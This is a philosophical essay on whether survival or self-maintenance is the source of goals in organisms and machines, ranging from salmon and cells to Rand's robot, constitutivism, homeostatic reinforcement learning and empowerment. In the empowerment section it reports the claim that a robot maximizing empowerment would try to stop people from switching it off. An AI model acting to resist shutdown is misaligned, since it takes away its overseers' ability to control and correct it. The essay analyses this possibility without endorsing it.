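Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, add the case of a migrating bird that flies to its old breeding ground even though the place can no longer support it because the climate has changed.

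The bird and the swimming bacterium are not much of a problem for the objectivist. Both are doing something that usually helps but doesn't help here, and a theory of norms should allow for mistakes. The same answer will not work for the salmon or the cells. A salmon's body breaks down after every successful spawning, and the cells have molecular machinery for killing themselves. If staying in existence were each cell's only norm, this machinery would count as malfunctioning whenever it killed the cell.

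The selected effects theory handles these cases easily, because past cells and fish left more relatives or descendants by dying in this way. A defender of the organizational account has to say that something other than the cell or the fish is maintaining itself. This is plausible for the cells between the fingers, which belong to a larger closed system, the body. It is less plausible for the infected bacterium, because it and its neighbours may not depend on one another.

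### Surviving through offspring

The salmon's case needs a different answer, because its offspring are not part of its body. Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011) tried to provide one in *Biological Organization and Cross-Generation Functions*. The organizational account requires a trait to help maintain the organization that produces it, and semen seems to fail this test. The father's body produces it, but it helps to bring about the offspring and does nothing to maintain the father.

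The philosopher Craig Delancey proposed in 2006 that biologists use two definitions of function, one for traits that sustain their bearer and one for traits that produce new individuals. Christensen and Bickhard had instead treated whole species and lineages as self-maintaining systems. Delancey objected that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, so it is hard to see how its own organization could give it an identity.

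Saborido and colleagues look for a smaller system. An individual organism also changes its material, shape and structure throughout its life. If each stage counted as a separate system, no organism would maintain itself, because the organization that made a heart would not be the one that the heart later kept going. They propose that the stages form one system because each passes its organization on to the next, with material continuity between them. A parent and its offspring also meet this condition, because part of the parent's body becomes part of the offspring. Together they therefore form one self-maintaining organization that lasts longer than either, and semen helps to maintain it.

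Whether a salmon survives spawning depends on what counts as the system. Spawning destroys the individual salmon, but if the system is the parent together with its young, spawning is how it keeps going, and the parent's death is like a tadpole losing its gills. Saborido and colleagues say that the choice between these views is only a matter of "zooming" and depends on what someone wants to explain. That is harmless for a biologist who wants to know what semen does, but it is a serious concession for anyone who holds that goals are objective, because the salmon's death is a failure under one choice and a success under the other.

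The objectivist could insist that both systems exist and that both norms apply, regardless of what anyone is trying to explain. Then nobody would have chosen either norm. But the two norms conflict when the salmon reaches the river, and the account gives no way to rank them.

It is also hard to see why zooming out should stop at two generations. Material continuity links the salmon to its grandparents, and presumably all living things to the first cells. If all of life counted as one self-maintaining organization, that organization could survive almost any organism's death, so the norm would rule out very little.

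Under the requirement of material continuity, a program could not survive by copying itself to another computer before shutting down. Even an exact copy would have the program's organization but none of its matter, so it would not continue the same self-maintaining system. A robot that built a second robot partly out of its own components might satisfy the requirement.

Reproduction doesn't explain every sacrifice. A childless person who drowns while rescuing a stranger has not passed on any bodily organization. Someone defending the claim that goals serve self-maintenance could say that the person was maintaining a community or a way of life. But if defenders can decide after seeing what somebody did whether the thing being maintained was the cell, the body, the family or the community, no action could count against their claim.

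### Self-concern and set points

Several theories try to get particular goals from self-maintenance by adding something to it. Sims adds monitoring. He defines self-concern as a system's tendency, when disturbed, to bring about states in which it can keep maintaining itself. Such a system measures its own condition and compares it with an encoded optimal range, or set point.

Sims thinks self-concern in living things requires at least three features, though he does not claim they are sufficient. The system has to control how it takes in and uses energy. The parts in contact with the environment have to carry information about both the outside and the system's own state, as skin does when a hot stove burns it. And the system's parts have to form a hierarchy in which they support one another and share a fate.

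A set point gives the charging robot a more definite goal than the viability kernel does. If the set point is 8 units, the robot should return to the charger whenever its charge falls below 8, even if it is only two steps away and could safely wait. But a set point of 6 or 7 would also keep it in existence. Survival rules out set points that are too low for the distances the robot travels, but it doesn't determine which of the others to use. The designer would normally choose, and the choice would affect how much sweeping the robot did.

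Sims himself says that a system can express self-concern in countless ways, and he distinguishes it from a person's concerns. His example is someone who still cares about survival while their ageing body gradually fails to return to healthy states. Self-sacrifice is the opposite case, in which a person decides to die while their body goes on regulating its temperature and blood sugar. Self-concern explains the regulation but not the decision.

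### Proxies for value

A set point specifies which internal state to restore but not how to restore it. Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell, by contrast, swims towards more food whatever the state of its metabolism.

Food here is a proxy for value, meaning a quantity that an organism can detect and that usually increases as its prospects improve. The organism only has to follow a gradient, such as rising sweetness or warmth, and does not have to represent survival or calculate what would promote it. Proxies are probably unavoidable, since no organism can detect everything that affects its survival. People notice hunger and cold, for example, but have no sense that warns them of deadly radiation.

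Proxies help explain how a norm of survival could lead to a goal such as sugar. They also explain why the bacterium swims towards something it cannot digest. It is following its proxy correctly, but in a place where doing so does not help it survive. This makes it harder to say what the bacterium's goal is. It has failed if the goal is food, but succeeded if the goal is whatever sets off its sensor. An objectivist who wants survival to be the source of the goal has to choose food, though the bacterium's behaviour fits either goal equally well.

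Following a useful gradient is also not enough to make a goal the system's own. When experimenters put metal beads in a thin layer of oil and applied a high voltage, the beads formed branching trees that repaired themselves, moved towards sources of charge and changed shape to get around obstacles. The trees also tended towards arrangements that dissipate energy faster, which may be enough to explain why they behaved as if they were trying to survive. If so, they lasted only because, in that dish and at that voltage, dissipating energy faster happened to preserve them.

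One way to distinguish the bacterium from the beads is to require that a system's self-production direct how it follows the gradient. The bacterium makes its sensors and the proteins that connect them to the parts it swims with. For the beads, the experimenters set the voltage, the size of the dish and the thickness of the oil, although the beads rearrange the charges on the oil's surface. This test seems reasonable, but systems can meet it to different degrees, and a robot with factory-made sensors would do badly on it.

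A proxy that passes the test is only one of many that would have worked. The charging robot could find its charger by following light, warmth, a radio signal or, if people usually sat near the charger, the sound of talking. A robot that followed voices would spend its time near people, while one that followed warmth might spend it near boilers, and both might survive equally well. The norm of survival excludes proxies that fail too often, but a designer, learning or luck determines which of the others the robot uses.

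### Goals that grow out of habits

Barandiaran and Rama make a bolder change by adding habits to what an agent maintains. Habits sustain themselves because repeating an action strengthens the connections in an animal's brain and muscles that lead it to act that way again. Barandiaran and Rama compare this to water that deepens a riverbed, which then directs more water. They consider a single habit more like a parasite than a subject. But a large web of interdependent habits can form an identity, and preserving that identity becomes the agent's most general goal. The web depends on the body but is distinct from it and has its own conditions for survival.

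Particular goals form a hierarchy below the goal of staying in existence. In Barandiaran and Rama's example, a guest at a party wants ginger ale in a favourite glass, which requires both the drink and the glass. The guest can get the drink from the fridge, a shop or a café, so if the fridge is empty, the guest tries the shop. If no source has ginger ale, the guest has to give up that goal and find some other way to feel at ease in company. Barandiaran and Rama trace such goals upwards, through comfort and friendship, to the maintenance of the whole web.

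On this account, a goal has to shape the whole course of an action, from how it starts, to how the agent adjusts to obstacles, to what happens afterwards. Success should lead on to something else, and failure should lead to another attempt, a new method or a change of goal that makes sense given the agent's other goals. A washing machine stuck in the same cycle fails this test, and so does a robot that stops and records "failed" with no further effect. The account doesn't define a goal as whatever state a system tends towards, because then the ultimate goal of every living thing would be death, and no agent could ever fail, since wherever it ended up would be its goal.

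This theory accounts for human goals better than the others. A smoker's habit damages the body but supports a daily routine and perhaps some friendships. A firefighter may enter a burning building because turning back would not fit the life they have built. The theory accounts less well for the firefighter's death, which ends the web of habits along with the body. The goal of keeping the web going has then failed completely, even if, as a defender could say, the firefighter was maintaining it until the end.

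The theory also risks making self-maintenance too easy. If an agent's identity consists of its habits, then any habitual act, such as drinking ginger ale, helps to maintain it. The best reply is that habits can undermine one another. Heavy drinking, for example, may destroy the job, marriage and friendships that made up the rest of the agent's web of habits. The norm of self-maintenance therefore rules out some habits, but it still permits any set that fits together, including a contented thief's, which may be as stable as a contented nurse's.

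The charging robot could fill its spare three quarters in this way. Suppose it learns from repetition and happens to pass a certain window in its first week. This makes it more likely to pass the window again, and other routines come to depend on that route. After a year, it goes out of its way to reach the window when someone blocks the corridor. No designer chose this goal, and survival didn't require it either, because the robot would have lasted as long if it had started by passing the stairs. Self-maintenance explains why the robot keeps the goal, but it acquired this particular one by accident.

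### A bias towards viability

In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) claim less for survival. They define goal-directedness as maintenance with a bias towards viability, and treat it as one of four conditions that other writers tend to conflate. The other three are autonomy, agency and open-endedness. An autonomous system regenerates the constraints that make it up. A system with agency adjusts how it interacts with its environment in anticipation of what may happen. An open-ended system can rebuild the variables, sensors, means of action and norms that define its future viability.

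They agree with Barandiaran and Rama that returning to a preferred state is too weak a test, since flames, hurricanes and thermostats can all show stable or recurrent behaviour. They focus on where the norm comes from. Attributing a bias to a system also claims less than attributing a rule to maximize its lifetime. The system has to lean towards states in which it can continue, but it can do so in many ways. The definition therefore describes goal-directed systems without specifying which goals they will have. The charging robot might have a bias towards viability whether it spent the rest of its time on floors or on pigeons.

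Open-endedness further loosens the link between survival and goals, because an open-ended system can change what its survival requires. Suppose the charging robot fits itself with a solar panel that adds 1 unit in every step. It then loses no charge when it is away from the charger, so every state in which it has any charge belongs to its viability kernel. As long as nothing breaks, it never needs to visit the charger again. Improving its self-maintenance has removed the one particular goal that followed from its need to survive.

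## Whether acting as such commits an agent to an aim

The charging robot lost a goal when it fitted itself with a solar panel. Some philosophers have looked for an aim that an agent could not lose in this way, because having it is part of being an agent. Their view is constitutivism, which Enoch (2011), in *Shmagency revisited*, describes as a family of views that hope to ground norms in whatever standards, motives or aims make something an agent. In its simplest form the argument runs:

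1. Every agent has a certain aim in acting, because behaviour without that aim is not action.
2. An aim sets a standard of success, which an action meets if it achieves the aim.
3. So this standard applies to every agent, whoever made the agent and whatever else it wants.

If the argument works, whoever builds an agent gives it the aim without choosing that aim, much as anyone who draws a triangle on flat paper gives it angles that add up to 180 degrees. If the aim were survival, every artificial agent would have survival as a goal that no designer chose.

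"Agent" has a demanding sense in this debate. In *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, Ferrero (2009) uses it to mean a being that can act in the light of reasons and can ask for and give them. Bacteria and the charging robot are not agents in this sense.

The view is attractive because it could end a chain of "why" questions. Silverstein (2016), in *Teleology and Normativity*, gives the example of someone building a ladder. The ladder should have rungs because otherwise nobody could climb it, and people should be able to climb it because that is what a ladder is for. Someone who still asks why has not understood what a ladder is. Constitutivists hope that questions about what to do end in the same way, with a fact about what acting is.

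### Self-constitution and self-understanding

Christine Korsgaard holds that to act is to constitute oneself. An agent makes itself an agent, and the particular agent it is, by following principles. Someone who gets out of bed to keep a promise, for example, makes herself a person who keeps promises. Silverstein explains that, on this view, asking why an action should constitute its agent is like asking why a house should give shelter. Kohler (2021) describes Korsgaard's standard as "perseverance of the self, so to speak", and notes that it applies to animals as well as people, though an animal need not be aware of it. This brings her close to the organizational account.

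Silverstein objects that Korsgaard's view leaves no room for acting badly. If self-constitution is what makes behaviour an action, then behaviour that fails to constitute the agent isn't an action, so it can't be a bad one. Aristotle accepted a similar result when he wrote that an eye that can't see is an eye in name only. Di Paolo had raised a similar objection to treating autopoiesis as a source of norms.

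Korsgaard replies that an action is less of an action when it unifies its agent less well. Silverstein thinks this makes criticism weakest when the agent most deserves it, because the worse an action is, the less the standard for actions applies to it. That doesn't seem to follow, because Korsgaard requires a thing to meet its standard only "to some extent" to belong to its kind. Once a leaky hut gives enough shelter to count as a house, the whole standard for houses could apply to it. But Silverstein is right that, on Korsgaard's view, nothing could be both fully an action and altogether wrong, whereas a false belief is both fully a belief and altogether wrong.

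David Velleman avoids the problem by distinguishing having the aim from achieving it. On his view, behaviour is action if the agent's drive to understand what she is doing regulates it, and the action is correct if she does understand. Someone who walks into the kitchen, forgets why, and stops to try to remember is acting, because that drive is regulating her behaviour. If she never remembers, she has still acted, but without achieving the aim. Velleman once proposed autonomy as the aim instead, but gave this up when critics pointed out that every autonomous action would then be correct.

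### Could the aim be survival?

A constitutivist who took survival to be the aim of action would have to follow Velleman to allow for failure. Behaviour would then count as action if the aim of surviving regulated it, whether or not the agent survived.

Suicide is a counterexample to the claim that all action aims at survival. A person who decides to die and carries out the decision acts on purpose. If the aim of surviving regulated every action, either this would not be an action or the person would be trying to survive without knowing it, and neither is believable as an account of every case. Ferrero discusses suicide in defence of constitutivism. On his description, a person considering suicide is still weighing reasons and must remain an agent long enough to carry out the decision, so a person's last exercise of agency can be to end it. Velleman's aim, unlike survival, is compatible with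 this, since people can understand what they are doing when they end their lives.

A program that finishes its job and stops raises the same difficulty. Suppose a museum uses a program to move its photographs to a new computer. The program checks each copy, tries again when the connection drops, restarts itself after a crash, and deletes itself when the last photograph has arrived. Until then it protects itself, because stopping early would leave photographs behind. If survival were its aim, deleting itself would be a failure, but it is part of the program's job.

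A constitutivist could deny that this program is an agent, and on Ferrero's definition it isn't one, because it doesn't weigh reasons. But a program that did weigh reasons could have the same last step. Denying that this second program is an agent merely because it doesn't aim to survive would make the first premise true by definition. We would still have to decide what to call something that plans, argues, corrects its mistakes and then stops.

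Korsgaard's version can be read more broadly, so that the self that perseveres is not the body. A firefighter who dies in a burning building may have remained true to who she was, and perhaps the museum's program remains true to itself by deleting itself on time. But perseverance in this sense does not require continued existence, so it cannot support the claim that an agent must aim to keep existing, which an objectivist who starts from self-maintenance needs.

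### Agents and shmagents

Even if every agent has some built-in aim, a being may not need to be an agent. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, imagines a "shmagent", a being that resembles an agent but lacks the aim. Told that it cannot act without aiming at self-constitution, the shmagent replies that it is happy not to act, and asks why it should be an agent. The rules of chess require a player to move the bishop diagonally, but they matter only to someone who has a reason to play, and the rules can't provide that reason. Enoch thinks the standards of agency likewise depend on a reason to be an agent, which has to come from somewhere else. The objection applies equally to any aim that a constitutivist proposes.

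Ferrero replies that agency is inescapable in two ways that chess is not. First, every other activity is an exercise of agency, including playing chess, giving it up and deciding whether to learn it. Second, a being that sincerely asks Enoch's question, whether to be an agent, is already an agent, because it is reasoning about what to do and the standards of agency govern that reasoning. Enoch suggests that an agent might take part half-heartedly, without accepting the aim as its own. Ferrero answers that going through the motions of agency is itself intentional action, whereas a person can go through the motions of chess without playing it.

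This is a good reply to a person who raises the question, but it doesn't show that everything has the aim. Ferrero accepts that some beings could be completely indifferent to agency. He thinks they are harmless to constitutivism because they cannot argue. If one of them made sounds like the shmagent's speech, this would be a bizarre coincidence, no more of a challenge than a parrot reciting it. He also sees no reason to expect such beings to live much as agents do.

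With artificial systems, the resemblance need not be a coincidence. Butlin's theory allows for a program that moves exactly like another but lacks the other's goal. An engineer could likewise train a program on a large amount of human argument until it produced the shmagent's speech and answered questions about it. Ferrero could still say that the program was either a real participant in the argument, and so an agent, or an elaborate parrot. But he could no longer dismiss the parrot as unlikely, and people talking to the program might not be able to tell which it was.

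A person can't choose from the outside whether to be an agent, but someone else can make this choice for a machine before it is built. Suppose an engineer has two equally effective designs for a cleaning robot. One has the constitutive aim, and the other is a shmagent, which lacks the aim and is cheaper to build. The engineer is an agent, so the standards of agency apply to her as she decides, but they don't apply to a robot that doesn't exist yet. Even if every agent must have the aim, she violates none of these standards by building the shmagent instead.

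If constitutivism is right, an artificial agent would therefore have an aim whose content no designer chose, even though a designer chose to make it an agent. The aim would still be the agent's own, just as a child's aims are its own even though its parents chose to have it. But a designer could avoid producing the aim by building a machine that isn't an agent, whereas the people who debate constitutivism are already agents and can't avoid it.

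### From an aim to a reason

Constitutivists usually want to show that agents have reason to meet a standard of success, not just that the standard applies to them. Silverstein argues that the standard doesn't by itself establish the reason. If someone aims to throw a ball of paper into a bin, the throw succeeds by definition if the paper lands there, but this doesn't show that the person has any reason to hit the bin. "Good" works in the same way when it describes how well a thing performs its function. Someone can call arsenic a good poison without recommending it. Similarly, a cotton knife is a bad knife, but that gives a knife-maker no reason to use steel unless somebody needs to cut something.

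Velleman argues that having an aim gives an agent a standard of success, and that this in turn gives it a standard of correctness. Silverstein accepts the first step and rejects the second. A constitutivist could support the second step by adding the principle that agents ought to pursue their aims, but that principle is itself a norm, and constitutivism was supposed to explain where norms come from.

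His own repair starts from practical reasoning, which normally ends in action. If action has a built-in aim, practical reasoning has the same aim. He proposes that a reason for action simply is a consideration that figures in practical reasoning that achieves this aim, though he admits that this is controversial. *The Shmagency Question* (2015) also argues that people on both sides have misunderstood where the authority of agency's standard comes from.

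Silverstein's repair has the odd consequence that an engineer who could choose the aim of a machine's reasoning would determine its reasons, though these would still be facts about the machine. Suppose one system's reasoning aimed at staying in existence and another's aimed at moving photographs. If reasons are whatever helps such reasoning succeed, a threat to the power supply would give the first system a reason to act, but it would give the second a reason only while there were photographs left to move. To avoid this consequence, a constitutivist would have to show that reasoning can have only one aim, in which case at least one of these systems would not be reasoning.

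In *What's in an Aim?*, Singh presents three challenges to theories on which a constitutive aim is a goal that regulates what an agent does. The first is that these theories do not explain the authority of the standard that the aim sets. If every agent has the aim, that explains why the standard applies to all agents, but not why it has authority over any of them. Similarly, a rule of etiquette would not gain authority just because everyone followed it.

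Singh's second challenge is that the theory does not extend from actions to attitudes. Philosophers often say that belief aims at truth, yet most beliefs form without any intention to reach the truth. A constitutivist might appeal to a general disposition towards truth, but a disposition strong enough to control belief completely would make wishful thinking impossible, and a weaker one would not explain why someone deciding whether to believe that it is raining considers only evidence about the rain. Velleman himself has given up the goal-based account of belief. Singh extends the problem to fear, which he takes to be correct if its object is dangerous. This also counts against treating survival as the standard for everything in an agent's mind, because fear of a real danger is correct on this account even if it makes the person freeze and die.

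Singh's third challenge is that goals belong to agents, not to actions or beliefs, so an action has no aim except the one its agent has in performing it. If norms come from agents' goals, he writes, constitutivism begins to look like a kind of subjectivism with the added claim that all agents share certain motives. An objectivist who hoped to find a goal in action that was independent of anyone's attitudes would end up relying on the agent's attitudes.

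Singh proposes replacing goals with commitments. Anyone who believes it is raining is committed to that being true, and Singh thinks the person creates this standard by an act of will. This may explain why norms have authority for people, but it explains little about a machine that merely keeps itself running, since wearing out is not an act of will.

### Rand's indestructible robot

The novelist Ayn Rand argued more directly that survival is the source of all goals. She called her philosophy Objectivism, but it is much more specific than the view that facts about a system determine its goals. In a passage that the Ayn Rand Institute reproduces, she imagines an immortal robot that moves and acts but that nothing can damage, destroy or change in any respect. Such a robot would have nothing to gain or lose, she argues, so it could have no values, interests or goals. *Critique of "The Objectivist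 Ethics"* reconstructs her reasoning roughly as follows:

1. Things are valuable only to particular entities, and only to those that face alternatives.
2. Only living things face alternatives, so things are valuable only to living things.
3. Whatever an entity acts to gain or keep is a value for it.
4. Every living thing acts to maintain its life for its own sake, and pursues nothing else for its own sake.
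5. So a living thing's own life is the only thing that is valuable to it for its own sake.

The critique adds the second half of step 4 as an assumption because the conclusion doesn't follow without it. The salmon that stops eating in order to spawn is evidence against that assumption.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied to Rand in 1971. According to an encyclopedia account that Check Your Premises quotes, he objected that she assumes what she needs to prove, that nothing can harm a non-living thing. Unlike Rand's robot, real robots can break down, sometimes because of what they do or fail to do. The charging robot faces an alternative every time its battery runs low. If facing an alternative is what matters, Rand's argument supports the idea that machines could have values, provided they are precarious enough.

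Nozick also denied that life must be a value just because there are no values without it. *Criticism of Nozick on Objectivism* (Conjectures and Refutations, 2015), a critical reply, discusses his comparison with cancer. Being cured of cancer is valuable, and only someone who has cancer can be cured of it, but this doesn't make having cancer valuable. So even if Rand were right that only mortal beings have goals, survival might not be one of their goals.

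Harry Binswanger, an associate of Rand's, answered Nozick in a 1977 letter. He imagined the indestructible robot collecting stones into piles and leaving footprints as it moved. He asked what, apart from its designers' wishes, would make the piles its goal and the footprints a mere effect. In an animal, he thought, we can tell the difference partly because the goal, such as circulating blood, benefits the animal's life.

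But we can tell the piles from the footprints without mentioning survival. The robot gathers the stones again if someone scatters them and goes round if someone blocks its path, but it carries on as before if someone sweeps away the footprints. These tests leave some uncertainty about exactly how to describe the goal, but they rule out the footprints.

Rand's example seems more convincing than it should because her robot is not only indestructible but also can't be affected by anything. A robot that nothing affects could not notice that its stones were missing, so it could not pursue them. A fairer test is a robot that can perceive and learn but can't be destroyed. We can easily imagine it trying to finish a pile of stones, or losing a game that it was trying to win. An article from the IEET, a technology think tank, similarly argues that an indestructible robot with human abilities would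 still have values. The Atlas Society's *Immortality and Value* defends Rand by pointing out that she never thought her robot was possible and used it only to show what being alive is like. That is fair, but the illustration works only if indestructibility by itself would remove the robot's goals.

Rand's followers argue that a person who chooses to live must treat long-term survival as an ultimate end, because consistently pursuing any other ultimate end would lead to death. They do not claim that anyone has a duty to survive. The claim about other ends is doubtful, because a robot whose only ultimate end was clean floors would still keep itself charged so that it could clean. The argument also makes survival a goal only for those who choose to live, so it does not show that survival is a goal regardless of an agent's attitudes.

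### What a machine's life form would be

The philosophers Philippa Foot and Michael Thompson judge a living thing by its life form, the way of living characteristic of its kind. Korsgaard (2020), in *The Origin of the Good and Our Animal Nature*, draws on Aristotle for a related view, that a living thing's function is to maintain its own form by feeding and reproducing, and that each kind does this in its own way. Porcupines, for example, defend themselves with quills, and dandelions spread their seeds on the wind.

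A life form gives a more specific standard than survival. A porcupine without quills would be defective even if a zoo's protection let it outlive every wild porcupine. The standard also fits the salmon, since a salmon that spawns and dies has lived as salmon do. Silverstein's point still applies, because a good specimen of a kind need not have any reason to be one, but it is not an objection if the question is only what counts as success.

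The life form of an artefact is much harder to specify. Korsgaard thinks an artefact's good depends entirely on its users. She doubts that lasting is part of a car's function, which is to carry people about, even though people say that good petrol is good for a car because it makes the car last longer. Plants are different, because fertiliser can be as good for the weeds as for the grass, whatever the gardener would prefer.

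A robot that rebuilt its own parts might resemble a weed, in that it would maintain its own form whatever its owner preferred, but it is hard to say what that form is. If it is the designer's specification, the standard comes from the designer. If it is set by what robots of that kind usually do, the first such robot has no others to be compared with, and a fault shared by a whole production line would not count as a fault. If it is set by whatever this robot does now, nothing the robot does could count as a failure.

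Robots that had been building other robots for many generations would be a better case. An observer could then describe how they live, as a naturalist describes animals, and the original specification might be out of date. But animal species change slowly, whereas a robot that could rewrite its own program might change its way of living in an afternoon. If a sweeping robot began counting pigeons instead, it would be unclear whether it was a defective sweeper or a healthy example of a new kind. Biologists occasionally face this question about an unusual animal. With these robots it might arise all the time, and whoever answered it would be choosing the standard for what counts as a defect.

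Korsgaard thinks that having a good involves more than having a form to maintain. She holds that all value depends on beings that value things, and that an animal has a good in a deeper sense than a plant because it finds some things welcome and others unpleasant.

### Goals from the agent's own desires

A subjectivist can go further and explain goals without appealing to life forms or built-in aims. On this view an agent's goals are whatever it wants, and survival is a goal only for an agent that wants to survive or wants something else that requires it. The wants must be the agent's own, not ones that an observer attributes to it from Dennett's intentional stance.

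The view handles the difficult cases easily. People who end their lives no longer want to live, or want something else more. The firefighter wants to get the child out. The museum's program, if it wants anything, wants the photographs moved, and Rand's robot, if it could perceive, might want a pile of stones. The view also explains why survival is a common goal without giving it special status. Most desires take time to satisfy, so an agent has to last long enough to satisfy them. Animals that disliked hunger and injury also left more descendants than those that did not mind them.

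Desires can also settle what counts as the agent's survival, which boundaries and measures of viability left open. A copy on another machine is enough for a robot that wants its memories to continue, but not for one that wants its current machine to continue. Nobody outside the robot has to choose between these standards. There still has to be a fact about which system has the desire, but a rough boundary may be enough for that.

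One objection is that bacteria would then have no goals. A subjectivist can accept this, because the bacterium's chemistry explains why it swims towards sugar, and calling the sugar its goal would only add a comparison with creatures that want things.

Subjectivists have a harder time saying what makes a state a desire. If a desire is only a tendency to bring something about, a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees. If desires require feeling, many machines that plan and learn may have none. If a state is a desire because of what selection or training shaped it to do, the agent's goals depend on facts about function, which is what some objectivists started from. The best answer is probably that a desire must play a wide role in what an agent learns, plans and gives up for other things. Whether a robot has such states would then be a fact about the robot. Subjectivists can accept this,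 because they hold that goals depend on the agent's attitudes, not that an observer decides what those attitudes are.

Subjectivism does not guarantee that a machine's goals are independent of its designer's choices either. An engineer might train a robot to want to survive, just as they might train it to want clean floors. The robot could also pick up desires that nobody planned, as it did with its route past the window, but those desires would not come from the need to keep itself going.

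On this view, to learn whether a self-repairing robot has survival as a goal, an engineer would have to find out what it wants. Watching it repair itself would not be enough, because it would do that to serve almost any lasting desire, and might do it with no desires at all. A better test would be to see what it does when survival conflicts with its other projects.

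## Artificial agents that must keep themselves going

Around 1990, roboticists began to build machines that could get around a cluttered room without an internal map, by sensing and adjusting as they moved. Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, objected that nothing in the room matters to such a robot. Its designers decide which of its actions count as good or bad, and they could decide otherwise. Froese and Ziemke wanted agents that generate their own values. They called this approach enactive AI, after the enactive school of cognitive science to which Varela and Di Paolo belong. Enactivists hold that a living thing's own activity determines what in its surroundings matters to it.

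In *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?*, Guckelsberger and Salge quote Froese and Ziemke's two design principles. Constitutive autonomy requires a system to generate its own identity at some level of description. Adaptivity requires it to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in relation to a limit on its viability. A designer could satisfy adaptivity alone by writing that limit into a robot, but Guckelsberger and Salge point out that a limit set from outside would violate constitutive autonomy.

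Di Paolo and Iizuka (2007) had already argued in *How (Not) to Model Autonomous Behaviour* that if a designer fully specifies a system's identity, and the system can't rebuild itself by its own actions, it can only follow the laws in its design, like a train on a track. In their view, it may learn and adapt, but it eventually meets a limit that its designer imposed and its own activity did nothing to create. They don't count physical limits, which also constrain organisms. They see no contradiction in artificial autonomy, because a designer could provide the right materials and conditions and leave the system to form itself.

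Their claim has two parts, and the part about rebuilding matters more. Suppose chemists assembled a bacterium molecule by molecule from a complete blueprint. They would have specified everything about it at the start, but from then on it would feed and rebuild itself as other bacteria do. It would be strange to say that it lacks a goal that an identical natural bacterium has. A full specification therefore rules out autonomy only if the system never remakes what the designer specified.

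Three questions help to show how far an artificial system meets this standard: what counts as the system continuing, who wrote the condition that ends it, and what would happen if somebody deleted that condition. A bacterium continues as long as its chemistry rebuilds the cell. Nobody wrote the condition that ends it, and there is nothing to delete, because its need for food is part of how the whole cell works. But if a programmer deleted the zero-fuel rule from Sowinski and colleagues' simulation, the forager would keep moving for ever. The answers show where an ending comes from, but not that it would be a failure.

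### Set points for a learning program

In homeostatic reinforcement learning, a program's reward depends on its own internal condition. In the simplest version, the designer picks a level H to monitor and a set point H*, and rewards each action by how much closer it brings H to H*:

reward = |H* − H before| − |H* − H after|

Suppose the charging robot has a 10-unit battery and a set point of 8. If it arrives at the charger with 5 units and charges for one step, it reaches 8 and earns a reward of 3. If it charges for another step, it fills the battery to 10 and loses 2, so it will learn to leave at 8. With a second level, such as temperature, the designer would also have to decide how many degrees of overheating are as bad as one missing unit of charge.

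Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) report in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* that programs that use internal states to switch between behaviours do better than standard ones, especially in complex environments. But nothing in the learning rule favours staying charged. If someone changes the set point from 8 to 0, the same program will learn to run its battery flat, earning one point for every unit it loses.

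Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, explain this by distinguishing an agent's ability to assess its own behaviour from the source of the standard it uses. A heating controller and a reinforcement-learning program can both assess how well they are doing, but people supply the standard. Rafiee and Sutton think this remains true of reinforcement learning in general, despite work on rewards for curiosity and on programs that construct some of their own objectives. Sutton co-wrote *Reinforcement Learning*, so this criticism comes from within the field.

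An objectivist could reply that the set point is only the designer's estimate of a need that the robot has anyway. A real robot with a flat battery stops, whatever number is in its program, so a designer who chose a set point of 0 would be wrong about what that robot needs. This is partly right, but a fresh battery can restart the robot, and the robot has other conditions that someone could try to preserve. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether self-maintenance in an artificial agent would mean keeping its battery charged, its hardware sound or its learned skills intact. They leave the question open, but a designer who writes set points has to answer it.

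### Keeping options open

Guckelsberger and Salge look for a value that a designer would not have to adjust for each body and task. Their candidate is empowerment, which measures how much an agent can affect what it later senses. In a given situation s it is:

E(s) = max I(S′; A)

A is the agent's action, S′ is what it senses next, and I is the number of bits that the action provides about the next sensation. The maximum is over all probability distributions on the available actions. If each action always has the same result, the formula reduces to log₂ of the number of results that the agent can tell apart.

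A robot that can sense its position and step north, south, east or west can reach four different positions in one step on an open floor, so its empowerment is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. In a corner with walls to the north and east, steps in those two directions leave it where it is. That leaves three possible results, so its empowerment falls to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If someone switches the robot off, no action makes any difference and its empowerment is zero.

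Guckelsberger and Salge treat zero empowerment as a kind of death, from which the agent can't recover without help. They argue that this describes death better than an energy level does, because switching off a fully charged robot leaves it charged but reduces its empowerment to zero. They infer that a robot designed to maintain its empowerment would try to stop people from switching it off.

Zero empowerment is a doubtful sign of death in animals. A person who faints cannot act or sense the results of acting, but usually wakes up soon without help. Guckelsberger and Salge could measure empowerment over a longer period, or count a heartbeat as an action. But they say that the calculation works for any division between agent and world, so someone would have to choose the division and the period. The period also affects behaviour. A robot that looked one step ahead might stay on open ground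 in a storm because a narrow shelter offers fewer moves, while one that looked a day ahead might take shelter.

They also make the stronger claim that a system that keeps its empowerment above zero has organizational closure, because it preserves its capacity to keep preserving that capacity. This doesn't follow if closure requires parts that renew one another. A robot that avoids stairs so it won't fall and get stuck protects its empowerment, but it doesn't make or repair anything. Guckelsberger and Salge accept that maximizing empowerment doesn't make an agent precarious. The designer has to build in precariousness, or it has to arise from the agent's dependence on its surroundings.

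Empowerment frees a designer from listing an agent's needs one by one. Once someone has chosen the boundary and the period, a robot's level of empowerment is a fact about the robot. But a designer still wrote the instruction to maintain it. If someone deleted that instruction, the robot would be just as able to affect what it sensed, but it would do nothing to preserve that ability.

### Agents that can be damaged

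Christov-Moore and colleagues, who include the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, think that designers should make artificial agents vulnerable and mortal. In most simulations, a program controls a body that can fall or collide with things, but nothing in the simulated world can damage the program itself. When the body "dies", the simulation restarts. The researchers propose that the agent's sensors, its motors and its way of choosing actions should all be able to deteriorate. For instance, a designer could make the motors weaken with use, or blur the agent's vision when its energy runs low. Death would be a terminal state, in which every action leaves the agent in the same state, with no restart.

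They expect such agents to cope better with unfamiliar situations, because an agent that has to protect its future options needs to understand causes and effects, including those that affect its own body. They also expect some agents to care for others. If an agent's options depend on other agents staying in good condition, it benefits from helping them, and it may come to treat a reliable partner almost as part of itself.

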